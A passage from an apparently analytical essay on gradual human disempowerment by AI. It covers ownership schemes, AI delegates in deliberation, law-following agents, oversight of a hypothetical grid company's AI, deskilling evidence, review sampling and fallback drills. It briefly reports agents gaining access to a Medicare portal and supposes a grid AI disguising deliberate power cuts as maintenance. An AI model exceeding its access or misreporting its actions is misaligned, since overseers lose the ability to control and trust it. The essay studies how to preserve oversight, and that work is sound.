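| Critch's care industries | People keep enough money to be worth serving | Not needed | Industry lobbying succeeds in every major economy | 2 |
| Drago and Laine's programme | Only people can own assets, and many own some | Stays valuable for at least several years | States keep AI out of boardrooms and power out of a few hands | 1 at first, 3 later |

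The ownership schemes assume that property rights will hold even if machines replace people and companies stop needing them. This assumption has some merit, because a government that confiscated citizens' shares would frighten every other shareholder, including the most powerful. But the protection is incomplete. In 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves without making private investors doubt their own property rights. A state's holdings abroad are therefore only as safe as its relations with the countries that host them, which Norway may have had in mind when it stopped excluding American companies.

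Individual holdings avoid that problem but are easier to lose. Drago and Laine point to Russia in the 1990s, where a small group quickly acquired the country's resources during a sudden economic transition. Limits on selling would help, but they would have to withstand pressure from citizens who needed the money and from buyers who wanted the shares.

The strategies work better together. Tools that keep engineers useful for another ten years would give a citizens' fund time to grow, the fund's payments would let patients keep paying for care, and the hospitals' lobbyists would have a reason to defend those payments. The difficulty is timing. Trammell and Ho warn that the range of politically feasible options may begin to shrink. Most owners could easily afford a levy of 0.6% a year, but a legislature has to pass it while citizens still have enough influence, and then refuse every later request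 to repeal it.

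## Elected bodies and citizens with AI assistance

Legislatures may be too slow to pass or defend such a levy once machines make most of an economy's decisions. Several writers would therefore give legislatures, courts and citizens AI systems, so that the public can decide in time what automated infrastructure is for. Contrary to step 3 of the argument for gradual loss, they hold that votes remain effective as long as voters understand what the machines are doing and can respond before the matter is settled.

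Good public decisions have often taken a long time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States rewrote its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Everyone affected could take part, and doctors and patient groups praised the new formula, but the process took 20 years. In that time, a grid company whose AI system revised the investment plan every quarter would have produced 80 plans.

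### The remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes a broad range of remedies, beginning with measurement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest reporting AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also measure how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. In politics, they suggest tracking how complex legislation has become, as a rough guide to whether people can still follow it. The grid company could likewise publish how often its board changes AI-drafted plans. A low figure would be hard to interpret, because the board might be inattentive or the plans might be good.

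Kulveit and colleagues also propose limiting AI directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. The researchers expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. Each one means losing some economic value, and the larger the loss, the more a company gains by evading the measure. A country that acts alone may also fall behind countries whose people have surrendered more control.

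The remaining remedies strengthen people instead of restraining machines. Kulveit and colleagues want faster and more representative democratic processes, and want AI systems or their outputs to meet a high standard of human understandability. A regulator could apply that standard by giving residents the grid company's plan and asking them to work out who would lose power in a given shortage. If most of them got it wrong, the company would have to rewrite the plan. The company might therefore have to give up some excellent plans that are too complicated for anyone to explain.

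They also recommend forecasting tools such as conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen if a particular decision goes ahead. Before a council chose between a coastal and an inland route for a power line, traders could bet on each route's yearly outages in separate markets. Organisers would refund all bets on the route the council rejected. If the prices implied three hours of outages for the coastal route and five for the inland route, the council would have some evidence for the coastal route. But traders might expect the council to choose the inland route only after a run of bad storms, in which case part of the difference would reflect the weather rather than the route.

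Kulveit and colleagues warn that making it easier for people to influence institutions may not be enough. They doubt that direct democracy would necessarily satisfy citizens better in the long run, partly because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful shifts in culture. For example, if AI companions and news feeds had persuaded most residents to accept household power cuts for the sake of growth, a faster vote would bring the cuts sooner.

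### An AI delegate and a rationing rule

An AI delegate is an AI system that represents a person's or group's interests in negotiation or public decisions. Kulveit and colleagues hope delegates could argue for people faithfully and faster than people can. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where delegates already debate on their users' behalf. Suppose the regional council used a similar system to decide who loses power in a shortage.

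1. The delegate interviews a resident. She says that her father depends on an oxygen machine at home, that she would accept short cuts for everyone else, and that no discount would change her mind. The delegate saves this in a memory that she can read and edit.
2. From that memory, the delegate writes a short opinion about rationing. It can do this while she is at work, or it can interview her about rationing first.
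3. Delegates read one another's opinions, propose rules where they find a gap, and rank all the proposals.
4. Software combines the rankings and announces a winner.
5. The resident checks what her delegate submitted. If she corrects it, the software recalculates the result.
6. The council makes the winning rule a condition of the grid company's licence. The company programs the rule into the equipment that disconnects customers, and the regulator tests it in a simulated shortage.

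Habermolt does roughly the first five steps. Its results bind nobody, so the sixth would be new.

For step 4, Habermolt uses the Schulze method, which compares the proposals in pairs. A proposal that beats every other one wins, but sometimes the majorities form a circle. Suppose that among 100 delegates, "households last" beats "short cuts for everyone" by 60 to 40, "short cuts for everyone" beats "highest bidder first" by 70 to 30, and "highest bidder first" beats "households last" by 55 to 45. The method then compares chains of victories, and a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest victory. "Households last" has a chain of strength 60 to each rival, and each rival's chain back has a strength of 55, so "households last" wins.

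The winning text also has to be precise enough for an engineer to program. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a joint statement, using opinions from ten debates on the site, with two AI models as judges. Habermolt's own method represented the delegates best, but its statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, though the judges disagreed sharply about how well it represented the delegates. A statement such as "Protect vulnerable customers" might win easily, but the company could program almost anything and claim to comply. The council would probably have to write the details itself and send them back for another ranking.

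### Whether delegates stay faithful

With a faithful delegate, a group should reach the same decision as it would with the user there in person. Low and colleagues couldn't measure that directly, so they measured how similar the delegates' opinions were to one another. On a scale where 1 means the closest possible match, opinions that delegates wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the delegate had first interviewed its user about the topic. The second figure is based on only 33 opinions. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words. Longer memories didn't make the opinions more distinctive, which suggests that delegates were filling gaps with views that came from the underlying models.

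Shared errors of this kind are much worse than random ones. Suppose 52% of residents want a rule that households lose power last, and 48% want a rule that favours data centres. If delegates misreport the views of 5% of each group at random, the first rule still wins with 51.8%. If they misreport the views of 5% of the first group only, because the model is biased towards data centres, the first rule's support falls to 49.4% and it loses, even if more delegates are added.

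Users could correct such errors but seldom do. Of 91 people whose site-hosted delegates had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. Some of the others were no doubt satisfied, but revision is uncommon even though Habermolt sends each user a weekly email about a recent action by their delegate, chosen for its risk of misrepresentation. Correcting a delegate's memory also changes only its later actions, so its old mistakes stay in earlier debates. For a rule that decides whether an oxygen machine keeps running, the council should probably require a fresh interview and the resident's approval before it counts a delegate's ranking.

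### Equal access and unequal influence

Even if everyone had an AI delegate, some people would get more out of theirs than others. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions in which delegates for simulated people divided a budget among four priorities. They scored each simulated person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one that person wanted, calculated as 100 minus half the total difference between the two budgets in percentage points.

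AI delegates had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Those that spoke later also did better, whereas a more analytical style made no detectable difference. Delegates running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the four other models, and delegates on Mistral Large had the least. A data centre company could easily pay for the best model and for advice on how to instruct it, but most households could not.

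In *Liberty by Design*, Jordan Fisher proposes a "computational birthright", a guaranteed amount of computing power for every citizen that nobody may sell or give away. That would equalise computing power but leave differences in skill and speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each delegate a fixed number of turns to speak, though they have not tested this. Counting one ranking per person, as Habermolt does, should also help, because a long message might sway other delegates but would add no votes.

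Some people would not want an AI delegate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which groups had to reach a common goal or risk a loss. Groups succeeded more often when AI agents played for them, but individual gains were very unequal, and most participants said they would prefer to play themselves. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that people are less willing to join a deliberation that AI helps to run, especially if they are sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, the result will lean towards the views of people who already trust AI.

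### Experiments on AI-assisted deliberation

Other systems help people deliberate for themselves. The best-known experiment is the 2024 "Habermas Machine" study, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group wrote down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One AI model drafted many statements that the group might agree on, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the predicted winner, then revised it in response to members' criticisms.

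The study involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original study, add that groups were less divided afterwards. The first drafts gave majority and minority views roughly proportionate weight, and the revised drafts gave minority views somewhat more. The team replicated its findings with a demographically representative sample. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes the replication as a virtual citizens' assembly of three weekly one-hour sessions, in which groups of four or five spent about 15 minutes on each question.

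Volpe objects that searching for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. The objection has some force for infrastructure. If everyone in the region can endorse a statement about a new power line, the statement may well not mention the one town next to the line.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to prepare for a three-person discussion of a real policy in one of three ways. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasoning without offering a view, others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot groups' discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than the video groups', while writing made no detectable difference. The benefit came almost entirely from groups whose members had disagreed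 at the start. Total opinion change was about the same in all three conditions, which suggests the chatbot did not push people towards a conclusion. However, the same AI model powered the chatbot and scored the discussions. Li and colleagues checked the scores against another model and a small sample of human ratings, but human ratings of every discussion would have been more convincing.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether people accept decisions that go against them. All 181 participants ended up on the losing side. Those who explored a chart of other people's predicted positions and listened to recordings of the experiences behind them rated the decision as more legitimate and trusted the process more than those who had not, but they weren't consistently keener to talk to their opponents. A council could use this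 method honestly to explain a hard choice, but a grid company could also use it to make residents feel better about a decision in which they had no part.

Anthis and colleagues also tested delegates with 746 people, who divided a budget using three methods. The participant argued directly with four AI agents, a delegate argued in the participant's place, or a single AI system interviewed the participant and then decided alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for arguing directly, 6.9 for using a delegate and 6.1 for the single system. Delegates came close to direct participation on a separate questionnaire about fairness. Some people felt they had lost their say, and one complained that the other agents had "steamrolled" the delegate. Nobody in the experiment deliberated with other people, so it didn't test how delegates compare with an ordinary public meeting. Participants split evenly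 when the researchers asked them about that comparison.

Participants in these experiments liked a statement, discussed a policy well or accepted a result, but none of them could give an order to a company that stood to lose money by obeying it. The experiments therefore do not show that participants could control an operator.

### AI oversight for legislatures and courts

*Liberty by Design* focuses on that missing power. Fisher expects the executive branch to automate first and leave the other branches unable to follow what it does. He would give the US Congress AI systems as strong as the executive's and as much total computing power. Congress's systems would read every instruction, output and reasoning step of the executive's AI. If they found unconstitutional behaviour, Congress could quickly suspend payment for the computing that the executive's AI runs on.

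A fictional chapter shows how AI might assist senators and judges in 2030. A sealed AI system reviews everything the executive does and passes only suspicious cases to a committee of senators, which keeps secrets from spreading. In court, AI systems argue both sides of a preliminary hearing within minutes, and a human judge decides whether a full trial should follow.

The idea transfers fairly well to a power grid. A regulator's AI system could read all 8,760 hourly schedules that the grid company's system produces in a year, which no human staff could do, and compare them with the licence. It could also detect that a new investment plan no longer included the household rule. The power to suspend computing transfers less well because, as with a developer's kill switch, it is safe to use only if the company has a working fallback.

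Legislators also need an AI system they can trust. Fisher suggests starting with one that people have built and audited, and having it audit the next one. Several independent chains would check one another, in case one failed. He stresses that this has to begin before AI development is fully automated. Even if it worked, people might decide little themselves. In Fisher's story, the senators notice something suspicious, ask their AI system what it recommends and approve its plan at once. He presents this as a success, but it looks much like the nominal oversight that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. For their oversight to be more than nominal, senators would need at least a competing recommendation and time to debate it.

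### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

Another approach is to build part of the restraint into the machines. O'Keefe and co-authors (2025) argue that advanced AI agents should have a general duty to obey the law. An agent would refuse an illegal action even if the action would benefit the person or company giving the orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates this proposal, which draws on the existing law of agency. That law assumes that human agents remain bound by the law and answerable for breaking it. Otherwise, an employer could profit by sending someone else to do the harm. Fisher wants a similar rule requiring government AI to follow the Constitution as the courts interpret it.

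A scheduler that follows the law could refuse an unlawful order, as the grid company's engineers once could. That would restore a little of the dependence described in step 2.

However, the scheduler's refusals could only be as good as the law. The scheduler should reject an order to break the household rule if that rule is a licence condition, but not if it appears only in the board's brief. An unjust government could also change the law first. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for people may miss actions that become harmful only at a machine's speed or scale. For example, a thousand AI agents might each lawfully raise a data centre's power use at the same moment and together cause a shortage. Many laws also depend on intent, which is difficult to apply to software.

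### Making a public decision bind

Even if a fair process produces the household rule, the rule might have no effect. Suppose the council puts it in the licence, but the company's AI system decides what counts as a shortage. The system could record a deliberate power cut to households as maintenance, and the company would appear to comply. The council would need to define a shortage by something the company can't relabel, such as the grid's frequency or the amount of unmet demand. The regulator would then have to compare the company's records with readings from household meters.

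The council also needs legal authority over the company, which may answer to a national regulator or run its scheduling software from another country. And it needs a penalty that costs the company more than breaking the rule would save. AI can help write the rule and detect violations, but it can't supply the authority or the penalty. A more useful trial than any so far would let a randomly selected group of residents set a real limit on a utility's AI system against the company's wishes. Researchers could check the meters a year later to see whether the utility had kept to the limit.

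## Whether people can notice a fault and take over

A fault that could black out a city needs someone to notice and correct it within minutes or hours, whereas reading household meters a year later would be enough to check whether a utility had kept to a public limit. Most of the proposals assume that someone can respond that quickly. Drexler's board, the certified operators in a grid control room, the overseers under the EU's AI Act and the senators in Fisher's story all need the skill to recognise a bad decision, enough attention to catch it in time, and some means of running the service differently. People could keep these posts but lose the ability to intervene usefully.

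### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits who think operators are unreliable try to eliminate them, but leave them whatever tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. The operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over an automated plant is harder than running it by hand was before automation. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who ran the plant well ten years ago but has only watched it since may perform like a beginner. They can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. They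 also need more skill than usual, because people generally have to take over when something has already gone wrong.

Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has no such time to prepare, so if they must act quickly, they do so with very little information.

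Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for no more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Automatic alarms are therefore needed to detect faults, but then somebody has to notice if the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

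If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operators can't check its decisions as it makes them. At best they can judge whether the results look acceptable. AI systems are even harder to check, because nobody can read off the rules a large AI model uses to produce a grid schedule, whereas the automatic controllers of 1983 followed rules written by an engineer.

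Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most expensive operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene and so get the least practice.

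Commercial aviation suggests that these problems are manageable. Autopilots fly airliners for most of a journey, yet flying has become much safer since 1983. But regulators require airline pilots to practise emergencies in simulators, and pilots still fly most take-offs and many landings by hand. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had gained their skills by running them manually, and that later operators would lack those skills. The grid company's first few successful takeovers would therefore be weak evidence of how well its staff would cope 15 years later.

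### When a person has the final say

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI each did alone and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

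The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. When people were better, combining the two produced results 0.46 better than either alone. When the AI system was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI system's own. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations.

Two tasks from one experiment in the analysis illustrate the difference. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's. If so, control room operators who lose skill become worse both at scheduling the grid and at knowing which of the AI system's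 schedules to reject.

This is a difficulty for proposals that leave the final choice to a person because the stakes are high. Combinations of people and AI also did worst on tasks like the one Drexler's board would have, choosing among a few finished options. They did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. Showing people the AI system's explanations or its level of confidence made no significant difference. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the work in advance, and their results were slightly positive but too few to be conclusive.

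The experiments mostly scored accuracy over a run of ordinary cases, but a control room also has operators for the rare case in which the system goes badly wrong. Suppose operators at the grid company cost it €2 million a year through needless overrides, but once in ten years they stop a schedule that would have caused €50 million of damage. Over those ten years they save the company a net €30 million, even though they make the average decision worse. The meta-analysis doesn't show whether people would catch that schedule.

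The experiments are also old by the standards of AI, since Vaccaro and colleagues stopped collecting them in June 2023. Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of medical studies, includes more recent results. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. It also cut the reading work by 44%. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, however, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly above the 74% scored by doctors without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

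People may ignore good advice from an automated system, but they may also follow bad advice, which is called automation bias. Sánchez describes experiments in which people read medical images much less accurately when the AI system made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Wrong advice from a model misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. This is a problem for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which relies partly on overseers being aware of automation bias. Sánchez, who selected the studies alone, cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

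### Doctors who work with and without AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the detector was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

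The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the detector arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

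The study was observational, so something else could have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The clinics hadn't recorded why more than a third of the patients came in, and the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have searched less carefully after getting used to AI assistance.

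*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI detector, while they used one, and after the researchers had taken it away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

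| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved with AI. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed detectably from its starting level, adjusting for differences between patients. A moderate loss is still possible, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase.

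Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had gone back to working without it. So the effect may be real but fade once doctors stop using AI. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when a detector was running.

An emergency on the power grid would be more like the situation in the Polish clinics. Operators who rely on the AI system every day would suddenly have to manage without it, and the first few hours would matter most. The Norwegian result suggests that they might recover their old performance with a few months of practice, which would help only in a long outage. The doctors in both studies also kept performing colonoscopies by hand. A grid operator who has stopped writing schedules gets far less practice, so neither study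 shows how much skill such a person would keep.

### Ohio and western Ukraine

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that controlling something requires the ability to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. Each of these abilities can fail while the others still work. The paper also argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI system gains it.

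The alarm software in FirstEnergy's Ohio control room stalled at about 14:14 on the day of the 2003 blackout, and the operators took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was in order. The main server failed at 14:41 and its backup 13 minutes later. An automatic page alerted the company's computer staff, who restarted the server. The alarms still didn't work after the restart, but the staff didn't check this with the operators.

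FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to disconnect customers and worked on the grid every day, but they didn't know they needed to act. The first of the three high-voltage lines failed at 15:05. Over the next half hour, neighbouring organisations telephoned with reports that didn't match the operators' screens. The operators recognised at around 15:40 that something was wrong with their own computers. The blackout began to spread uncontrollably at about 16:06.

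The case involved no AI system, so it is not evidence about AI in particular. But it confirms Bainbridge's worry about failed alarms, which applies to any control room where people rely on software to alert them to problems. Practice in manual operation would not have been enough, because the operators needed a separate source of information and a rule for what to do when it conflicted with their screens.

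On 23 December 2015, operators at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine could see a cyberattack happening but couldn't stop it from their desks. Hackers who had spent months inside the companies' networks took control of the operators' computers and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power. The hackers also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls. The companies couldn't close the breakers remotely because the hackers had damaged the devices that linked the substations to the control rooms.

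The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. Their control centres took months to recover fully, so staff kept running parts of the grid manually. This is probably the clearest real example of a working fallback on a power grid. The companies still had breakers with manual controls, people who knew how to use them, and enough vehicles and staff to reach the substations.

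The Ukrainian crews had two advantages that an operator facing a faulty AI system might lack. Everyone knew at once that something was wrong, because the lights had gone out. The crews' aim was also fairly simple, because they were returning the breakers to their earlier positions. If the grid company's AI system had been neglecting maintenance for three years, nobody could undo that in an evening, and there might be no earlier state worth returning to.

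### Reviewing 10,000 actions a day

Some faults cause no blackout, so someone has to look for them. Suppose the grid company's AI systems take 10,000 actions a day, such as changing a generator's output or postponing a repair, and 10 of those actions are faulty. At four minutes per action, a reviewer can check 120 actions in an eight-hour shift. Five reviewers can therefore check 600, or 6% of the day's actions.

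If they choose the actions at random, each faulty one has a 94% chance of escaping them. The chance that they see at least one of the ten is

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%

Seeing a fault isn't the same as recognising it. If the reviewers recognise 70% of the faults they see, each fault has a 4.2% chance of being caught (6% × 70%), and the chance of catching at least one falls to

1 − 0.958¹⁰ ≈ 35%

More reviewers would help, but slowly:

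| Reviewers | Actions checked | Chance of catching at least one fault | Faults caught per day, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 35% | 0.4 |
| 31 | 37% | 95% | 2.6 |
| 60 | 72% | Over 99% | 5 |
| 84 | 100% | Almost certain | 7 |

Even with 84 reviewers checking everything, three faults a day would get through. The 70% detection rate is also probably too high. Each of the 84 would see a faulty action about once every eight working days, which is close to rare enough for people to stop paying attention. If reviewers also wrongly flagged 2% of sound actions, the five reviewers would raise 12 false alarms and 0.4 real ones a day. Their managers, and then the reviewers themselves, might soon assume that the AI system was right.

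Random checks are much better at finding a fault that repeats than one that happens once. If the same cause produces all ten faulty actions every day, five reviewers have an 88% chance of catching an example within five days. They could then search for the rest. But they get only one attempt to catch a single action that could wreck a transformer, with a 4.2% chance of success. For that kind of action, the company needs automatic limits on the equipment itself.

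The company could have another AI system choose which actions the reviewers see. If the 600 it chose included eight of the ten faults, the reviewers would catch between five and six faults a day instead of fewer than one. This would be inexpensive and worth doing, but the reviewers would then depend on the selecting system just as FirstEnergy's operators depended on their alarms. They should still check some actions at random to learn what the system misses.

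Delays in noticing and reporting a fault can be long even when an AI developer is responsible. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI discovered this in August and reported it to the government in September. The case has little else in common with a power grid, but if a fault went unnoticed for two months in a system that takes 10,000 actions a day, the system would take about 600,000 actions in that time.

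### Reviewing a few large plans

Under Drexler's arrangement, people would review plans instead of actions, which would spare them most of this work. If the board considers four plans a year, it can read all of them, so the share reviewed rises from 6% to 100%. The chance of catching a serious fault in a plan is then the chance that the board recognises it.

A board member may have little chance of noticing a fault in a company's ten-year plan. A reviewer can compare a transformer setting with thousands of others, but no ten-year plan is quite like another. According to Bainbridge, people develop working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. A board member sees results only for the plan the company builds, and perhaps only after leaving the board.

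Adding reviewers helps only if they don't all miss a fault for the same reason. If each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing that a plan underestimates drought, and they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is about 66%. If all three rely on the same AI-written summary and it omits the drought assumption, the chance may be close to zero. The board would do better to have one reviewer start from the raw data without seeing the summary, even though this would be slow.

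FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US federal agencies, points out that a reviewer can satisfy a rule requiring human involvement without having the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. Reviewing fewer and larger decisions gives people more time but not more expertise, and it may remove the routine work that used to build that expertise.

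### What a fallback costs

A supervisor who has recognised a fault still needs another way to run the service. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, a 2026 opinion piece in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, distinguishes human override from operational fallback. If operators no longer practise the task and the company has removed its other sources of information, switching off the AI system may just take away something they depend on.

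RAND proposed a reserve of critical workers but did not estimate its cost, so these figures are only an example. The grid company keeps 40 extra operators at €4 million a year, as before. It also runs four drills a year at €250,000 each and buys €20 million of spare equipment that lasts 20 years, which works out to €1 million a year. The total is €6 million a year, or 0.6% of its €1 billion turnover. If the company serves a million households, that is €6 per household a year.

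Suppose the fallback would shorten a failure of the AI system from five days of power cuts to one, and each day without power costs a household €50. Avoiding those four days would save €200 million, so the fallback pays for itself if the chance of such a failure is at least 3% a year, or about once in 33 years.

But if the company itself would lose only a tenth of that amount in compensation and missed revenue, the fallback saves it €20 million per failure and is worth keeping only if the yearly chance of failure is above 30%. The economic case for making fallbacks a legal duty is that a company could correctly calculate that a fallback isn't worth its cost to the company, even when it is well worth it for the region.

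Unless the company maintains a fallback, its dependence on AI grows even if nothing visibly changes. Suppose it stops replacing its 40 operators and a tenth of those remaining leave each year. If running the grid without AI takes 25 operators, the company has 26 after four years and 24 after five. It loses its fallback in the fifth year, probably without anyone remarking on it, because the AI system still works well. RAND Europe warns that weaknesses such as lost skills may emerge gradually and be hard to detect until after a disruption.

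After that, the company has to rebuild the skill instead of maintaining it, and the people who could teach it are leaving too. RAND mentions nuclear scientists who tried to restart production of some weapons materials but couldn't reproduce an essential component from the 1970s and 1980s. Restoring the ability took substantial investment. The grid company's AI supplier could also charge more, because it would notice that the company could no longer manage without it.

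The company could keep its older scheduling program, which follows rules that engineers understand, and a smaller team who can run it. This would be cheaper than keeping enough people to do everything by hand. The program would use more fuel than the AI system, but that would hardly matter for a week. To keep it usable as a fallback, the company would have to run it regularly, update it whenever the grid changed, and connect it to sensors that didn't depend on the AI system.

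Small utilities may not be able to afford even this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on infrastructure operators with few cybersecurity resources, suggests that the best advice for them may be to hold a "Day Without Internet", a drill in which they run the service manually. For a town's water supply, with a few pumps and valves, the drill could be fairly cheap, but it would be much harder for a regional grid.

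### Unannounced drills with the AI switched off

None of the experiments measured what a utility most needs to know, whether its own staff could run its own system after years of relying on AI. The utility could find out directly. A yearly drill on a date that everyone knows is a weak test, because managers can put their best people on that shift and postpone difficult maintenance. A stronger one would work like this:

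1. The regulator picks dates and times at random, including nights and weekends, and keeps them secret. It leaves out only periods when the grid is already under strain.
2. It sets the standard for passing in advance, such as restoring normal frequency within a set number of minutes and leaving no household without power because of the drill.
3. At the chosen time, an engineer switches off the AI system's control. The people on duty run the grid for 24 hours with the fallback, and the company can't call in anyone who would not be available in a real emergency.
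4. The AI system keeps calculating in the background without controlling anything. A separate engineer can reconnect it if the drill becomes dangerous.
5. The regulator publishes the result, including how long the staff took to stabilise the grid and what they had to stop doing.

The first few drills should take place on a simulator, or with only part of the AI system off, because starting with a full shutdown could cause the blackout that the drills are meant to prevent. The Mail & Guardian piece recommends occasionally running a control room with some of its AI unavailable, so that staff learn which decisions become slower, which need extra approval and which operations they have to suspend.

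People easily notice when a system is switched off, so the regulator also has to test whether they notice when it is faulty. It could feed a few bad schedules into a simulator that looks exactly like the real control room, and occasionally silence the alarms. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Keeping the planted faults out of the live system would avoid most of that problem, though operators on a simulator probably expect trouble and watch more closely than usual.

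A few successful drills would prove little. If a utility passes 12 drills in a row, its true chance of failing one could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 passes in a row. One utility running four drills a year would need almost 15 years, by which time its staff and software would have changed, but 15 similar utilities could do it together in one year. The pooled result would describe the group, so each utility would still need its own record to show whether it was getting better or worse.

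The most informative comparison would be between operators who ran the grid before the AI system arrived and those who joined afterwards. If both groups did equally well after ten years, drills and training would have solved the problem Bainbridge described, at least for that utility and the kinds of failure it had practised. If the newer operators did much worse, the utility would have been relying on the skills of people who were about to retire, and the regulator would have good reason to refuse any further handover to AI until the newer operators could pass without their older colleagues.

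## Whether competition removes human control

Drills, spare equipment, extra operators and the time people take to decide all cost money. According to step 1 of the argument for gradual loss, companies that accept these costs fall behind rivals that don't, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive," as Kulveit and colleagues put it. Whether that happens depends on how much oversight slows a company down, for how long, and whether its rivals have to pay for oversight too.

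### The cost of oversight over 20 years

Suppose two companies start at the same size and would both grow at a rate *g*, but one keeps people in charge, which lowers its growth by *c* a year. After *t* years, its size relative to its rival is

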